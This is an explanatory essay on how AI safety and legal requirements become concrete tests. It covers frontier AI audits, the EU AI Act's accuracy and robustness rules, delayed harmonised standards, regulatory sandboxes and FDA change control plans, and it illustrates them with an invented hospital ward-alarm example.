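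Safety engineers could help test whether gaps in a company's safety documents come from a lack of expertise or from pressure to release. They could mark every missing argument in the company's next safety document, and an observer could record what the company did with the comments. If it filled the gaps and sometimes delayed a model as a result, it had mostly lacked expertise. If it improved the wording but kept every release date, the cause was pressure to release.

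### What auditors would have to check

Outsiders can make such comparisons only with access to the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the whole organisation, including models that only staff use, information security and how managers make decisions. It defines four levels of assurance. The first, the recommended baseline, matches the best current practice. The second requires more confidential information and relies less on the company's own statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice.

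Their proposal addresses the problem of the changing ward. Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. An audit of the ward alarm would expire on the day the hospital cut the night shift to two nurses. New tools or wider access could cause a finding about a frontier model to lapse within days.

Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, as they did for the Nimrod. Many of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies or promote auditing, so they have an interest in the practice's growth. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. Three of the four, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, employ some of the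 proposal's authors. The rules for the assessments cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

The Nimrod review suggests that these assessors will learn little by checking that a safety review took place, because the Nimrod's paperwork would have passed that check. They would learn more by picking one important claim, asking the engineers who run the system every day how that claim could be false, and checking whether the safety case covers their answer. They could also ask how many reviews have stopped or delayed a model. If none have, the company's models may be excellent, or its reviews may be impossible to fail.

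## How legal requirements become tests

OpenAI largely decides for itself what its safety documents must show. A company that wants to sell the ward alarm in the European Union will have less freedom, because the EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices and recruitment tools. Under Article 15, such a system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life. Lawmakers delayed this requirement in July 2026 but did not change its wording.

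A computer cannot test for "appropriate", so people have to turn the word into a measurement, a pass mark and a verdict. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into three levels: lawmakers write general obligations, standards explain what these mean for particular technologies, and developers turn the explanations into software requirements and tests. The last level involves several choices, which the ward alarm example illustrates with invented figures.

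| Step | Who takes it | Result for the ward alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | EU lawmakers | The alarm must be appropriately accurate |
| Standard | A European standards committee | General rules for choosing and reporting measures of accuracy |
| Metric | Manufacturer | The share of deteriorating patients flagged at least two hours before they need intensive care |
| Threshold | Manufacturer | At least 90 percent |
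| Test result | Manufacturer or a laboratory it hires | 460 of 500 patients, or 92 percent |
| Judgement | An outside assessor, and later a public authority | Whether 92 percent is good enough for a hospital ward |

### Two detectors with the same accuracy

In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of all answers that are correct. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked for standards, it used the word more broadly to mean how well a system performs the task it was designed for. A developer who reads only the word "accuracy" in a requirement could easily measure the wrong thing.

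Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* that 99 percent accuracy may suit a security camera that sends alerts, but would be unacceptable for detecting pedestrians from a self-driving car. Suppose a test has 10,000 images, of which 100 show a pedestrian. A detector that never reports anyone is right about the other 9,900, so it is 99 percent accurate. A second detector misses 5 of the 100 pedestrians and raises 95 false alarms. It also makes 100 mistakes, so it has the same accuracy.

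Counting only the pedestrians would distinguish the two detectors, but it would not determine the threshold. A camera may photograph a visitor dozens of times before they reach the door, and a guard can look again, whereas a car may have only a second or two to detect a pedestrian. The car's misses also tend to occur in a row, because a dark coat that hides someone in one image will probably hide them in the next.

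Article 9 of the Act requires companies to define metrics and thresholds before testing and to make them appropriate to the system's purpose, but it does not specify the thresholds. Each company therefore sets its own. It knows the most about its system, but it also has the strongest reason to choose lenient thresholds.

Article 15 would not normally apply directly to either detector. An ordinary camera may not count as high-risk, and cars come under separate vehicle laws, which the EU intends to bring into line with the Act's requirements. Article 15 would apply to the ward alarm if medical device law requires an outside assessment of the alarm.

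The robustness requirement can lose even more of its meaning when it becomes a test. Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems, and it mentions backup plans. An existing international series of standards covers only the robustness of neural networks. If the European committee adopted only tests of the network, they would cover one component, although the requirement applies to the whole system.

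According to Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, the outside assessor mainly audits the manufacturer's documents. An assessor who sees "92 percent" still has to ask whether the 40 missed patients had something in common, such as a pacemaker.

### A standard that started again

The law's requirements are supposed to become tests largely through harmonised standards, which "translate legal requirements into technical specifications", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Standards are voluntary. A company may instead rely on its own reading of the law or on a lawyer's opinion, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, but it then gets no such presumption.

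Some product laws also let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, manufacturers keep that option only if they also follow harmonised standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

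Most of these standards do not exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A standard on quality management came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

The standard for accuracy has been especially slow to start. Germany's standards body, DIN, opened a project on a combined accuracy and robustness standard in May 2025, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*. Serbia's standards body, ISS, records that the country's comment period on that draft closed on 6 January 2026. As of July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list of the committee's major drafts, included a standard for testing computer vision but no general standard for accuracy or robustness.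 On 4 August, DIN opened a new project on accuracy alone.

The new project may reuse much of the old text. But StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned standard as "not specific to any particular sector", so it is unlikely to specify whether 92 percent accuracy is enough for a ward. It could still help by requiring manufacturers to report accuracy for different groups of patients and justify the threshold.

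Lawmakers postponed the Act's deadlines partly because the standards were missing. The requirements were due to apply to many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. They will now apply on 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time. If the standards are late again, companies will face the same uncertainty at the new deadlines.

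A shortage of experts may be part of the problem. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* is an appeal for people who know about accuracy and robustness to join the committee. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible for the standards, decided to have a small group of experts already active in the work finish six of the most delayed drafts, hoping to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A smaller group can agree faster, but it is also more likely to lack someone, such as a night nurse, who would notice what a metric leaves out. The European Ombudsman has already dealt with a complaint from someone who had questioned the Commission about the range of experts on the committee.

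### Testing under supervision

Companies can also ask an authority what the law means before they sell a system. Articles 57 and 58 of the Act provide for regulatory sandboxes, where a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Financial regulators have used similar schemes since 2016. The company and the authority first agree on a plan, which may include tests in real conditions. At the end, the company gets written proof of what it did and a report. It can use the report in a later assessment, but the report does not certify that the system complies.

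Each EU country must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline, though countries may share one. Some have made progress. Authorities have a lot of freedom in how they run their sandboxes, and Landa-Oregi and colleagues report the European Parliament's concern that companies might choose a sandbox because it is less strict. Under Article 58, the Commission is to set common rules on who can take part and how participants apply and leave. It published a draft in December 2025.

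The new dates leave some companies little time. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a recruitment company there will have four months to test its system before the requirements apply, and the makers of the ward alarm will have a year.

### A tool for three groups in Luxembourg

A company and an authority can follow the same rules and still misunderstand each other's evidence. In September 2026, Landa-Oregi and colleagues, from the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, described a digital tool meant to help. It guides users from a legal requirement to suitable tests, runs the tests, shows the results on a shared dashboard and writes a report. The researchers intend it as a boundary negotiating artifact, something people use to work out a shared meaning.

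They designed it for three groups, drawing on their experience of assessing AI systems for companies. Companies developing AI often did not know which test to use, how to run it or what the results meant for compliance. Technical experts knew how to test, but spent a lot of time finding tests, connecting them and combining the results by hand. National authorities knew the law, but had little or no expertise in assessing AI, depending on the country.

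The design went through three rounds:

- In the first, the team described the concept to ten people at a technology conference. Only the technical users really understood it, so the team planned a simpler route for authorities.
- In the second, the team showed a working prototype to 40 people at an AI festival in Cannes and to 60 at a workshop for authorities and EU initiatives. It was still too technical. Some companies needed only a checklist, and others could not work out for themselves how to describe and classify their system.
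- In the third, the team added checklists and a form for describing the system. It presented the new version to 30 people at the next edition of the first conference and discussed it with another 40. Both technical and non-technical users liked it.

The first round is good evidence that a tool for translation can easily need translating itself. The later rounds show that the designers responded to criticism, but not that the tool works. People watched demonstrations and gave their opinions, but nobody had to decide whether a real system complied. Landa-Oregi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave evaluation with users in a working sandbox for later. Confidentiality agreements also prevented them from publishing quotations or details of individual cases.

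They conclude that the groups' main problem is a lack of shared understanding, not a lack of information. Their account of the authorities suggests it could instead be a lack of experts. A dashboard can make a figure like "99 percent" easy to find, but someone at the authority still has to know enough to ask what it is a percentage of. Researchers could test such a tool by showing officials the same result for a security camera and for a self-driving car, then checking whether the tool helped them reach different verdicts for good reasons.

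### How the FDA approves a model that will change

A test applies to one version of a model, but developers may want to retrain the model every year. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one.

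The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is not binding. It recommends three parts, which might look like this for the ward alarm:

| Part | What the manufacturer specifies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The exact changes it plans to make | Retrain once a year on the hospital's recent patients, with the same inputs and purpose |
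| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each update | Install the update only if it flags 90 percent of deteriorating patients, and 85 percent in each listed subgroup, on data kept out of training |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together | The model may suit local patients better, but may also learn that a full intensive care unit admits fewer people |

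The FDA can approve the device once and still allow retraining because it approves the limits and the procedure along with the first version. If an update fails the agreed test, the manufacturer does not install it. The manufacturer has to apply again to use the alarm for children, which is outside the plan. Changing the plan usually requires a new review too.

A plan should limit the number of attempts or require a second test, because repeated attempts make it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. If each inadequate version has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the manufacturer trains 20 and tests each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The plan covers only changes that the manufacturer makes, not changes on the ward such as less frequent nurses' rounds.

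*Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability* (Mansi and Riedl, 2024) describes the FDA as requiring AI devices to stay "on leash", with developers always able to explain how a system will change. That description fits the plans well, but they are optional. Manufacturers have used them for several years. In February 2020, before the law mentioned such plans, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps people take ultrasound images of the heart, with one in place. This shows that a manufacturer and the FDA can agree on changes in advance. Finding out whether updated models serve patients better would require results from before and after each update.

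### One number for one device

Article 43 of the AI Act also lets an AI system that keeps learning change without a new assessment, if the company specified the changes at the first assessment. Under both regulatory regimes, the manufacturer proposes the metric and the threshold.

FDA change control plans and European standards differ mainly in when someone else examines the choice of test and threshold. An FDA reviewer looks at the proposed test for a particular device and can object that 85 percent is too low for patients with pacemakers. A European standard has to work for recruitment software as well as ward alarms, so it leaves that question to the manufacturer and the assessor. Once the standard exists, though, everyone can see the same rules and compare products more easily. A change control plan is a private agreement about one product, and a competitor or a hospital may see only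 a summary.

The FDA's method needs enough reviewers who understand both medicine and machine learning. Europe spreads the work among many assessors and authorities, which may allow it to handle more products but makes inconsistent verdicts more likely. For the ward alarm, the FDA's method seems better at preserving the meaning of a requirement, because the people who write the test and the people who judge it discuss the same device. No study has yet compared the results of the two methods, and Europe's requirements do not yet apply.

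### Can lawyers and test houses act as brokers?

Lawyers are obvious candidates to translate between these groups. Mansi and Riedl argue that lawyers shape AI twice, first by writing the rules that developers follow and later by interpreting those rules when something goes wrong. But Mansi and Riedl also describe obstacles. Lawyers who tried one explainable AI tool expected it to support its conclusions with facts and citations, as a legal argument would. Some legal scholars use "interpretable" for models that people can understand directly, while one group of computer scientists used it for explanations added afterwards. A lawyer and an engineer could therefore sign a contract for an "interpretable" alarm and expect different products.

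Lawyers also work for clients. After a patient's death, the family's lawyer and the doctor's lawyer may both understand the alarm's 92 percent figure and present it in opposite ways. This is legitimate advocacy, but a broker has to report the inconvenient facts too. If engineers tell a company's lawyer that the system "misses most patients with pacemakers" and the lawyer tells the authority only that it "meets its threshold," the lawyer has understood the engineers but withheld what the authority needed.

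Test houses, known in EU law as notified bodies, are closer to brokers. The Act requires them to have staff who know both the technology and the legal requirements, which is roughly a legal demand for interactional expertise. The 2026 amendments add a list of codes for types of product and technology, so that authorities can limit each test house's approval to the systems it is competent to assess.

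But the Act also forbids test houses from doing consultancy that could compromise their independence. They can tell a manufacturer that its evidence is inadequate, but they should not design better evidence and then judge it. Manufacturers usually choose and pay their test house, which gives it a reason not to be stricter than its competitors. The technical experts in the Luxembourg study have more freedom to translate, because they know the legal requirements, run the tests and advise both sides. They do not make the final decision, so the system still depends on an authority that can understand them.

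Researchers could plant a weakness in a ward alarm's subgroup results and see whether test houses miss it, or notice it and approve the alarm anyway.

### When vagueness helps

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that lawmakers cannot remove all uncertainty in advance, and that a limited amount is useful because it makes companies, experts and authorities discuss what a requirement should mean. They warn that standards fixing too much too early may soon be out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes. They also cite a workshop on human oversight where participants found vague requirements difficult but valued the room they left for different points of view.

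This argument is reasonable but has little evidence behind it. A workshop cannot show that vague laws lead to safer products. Three of the five researchers also helped to design the Luxembourg tool, which would be less necessary if the law were clear. Vague laws are also expensive to comply with. According to the 2026 amendments, delays in standards and national oversight made compliance a heavier burden than expected. Large companies can pay lawyers to interpret an unclear rule and send staff to the committee that will clarify it. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues accept that powerful companies may push standards towards whatever is easy to build or sell.

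The requirement leaves the threshold open, which is useful because no single number suits both a camera and a car. But it also fails to define what the number counts, so a company can report 99 percent for a detector that never finds anyone. A good standard could define how to count and still let people who know the ward argue about how much is enough.

Those arguments help others only if someone records them. Authorities are supposed to share what they learn from sandboxes, so a second manufacturer could find out why the first needed a higher threshold for a heart ward. Two countries could test whether the remaining vagueness in the law is useful by assessing the same alarm. If they set different thresholds because one country's wards have fewer nurses, the vagueness would be useful because it allows for judgement. But different thresholds for similar wards would mean that the manufacturer's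 result depends on which office it applied to.
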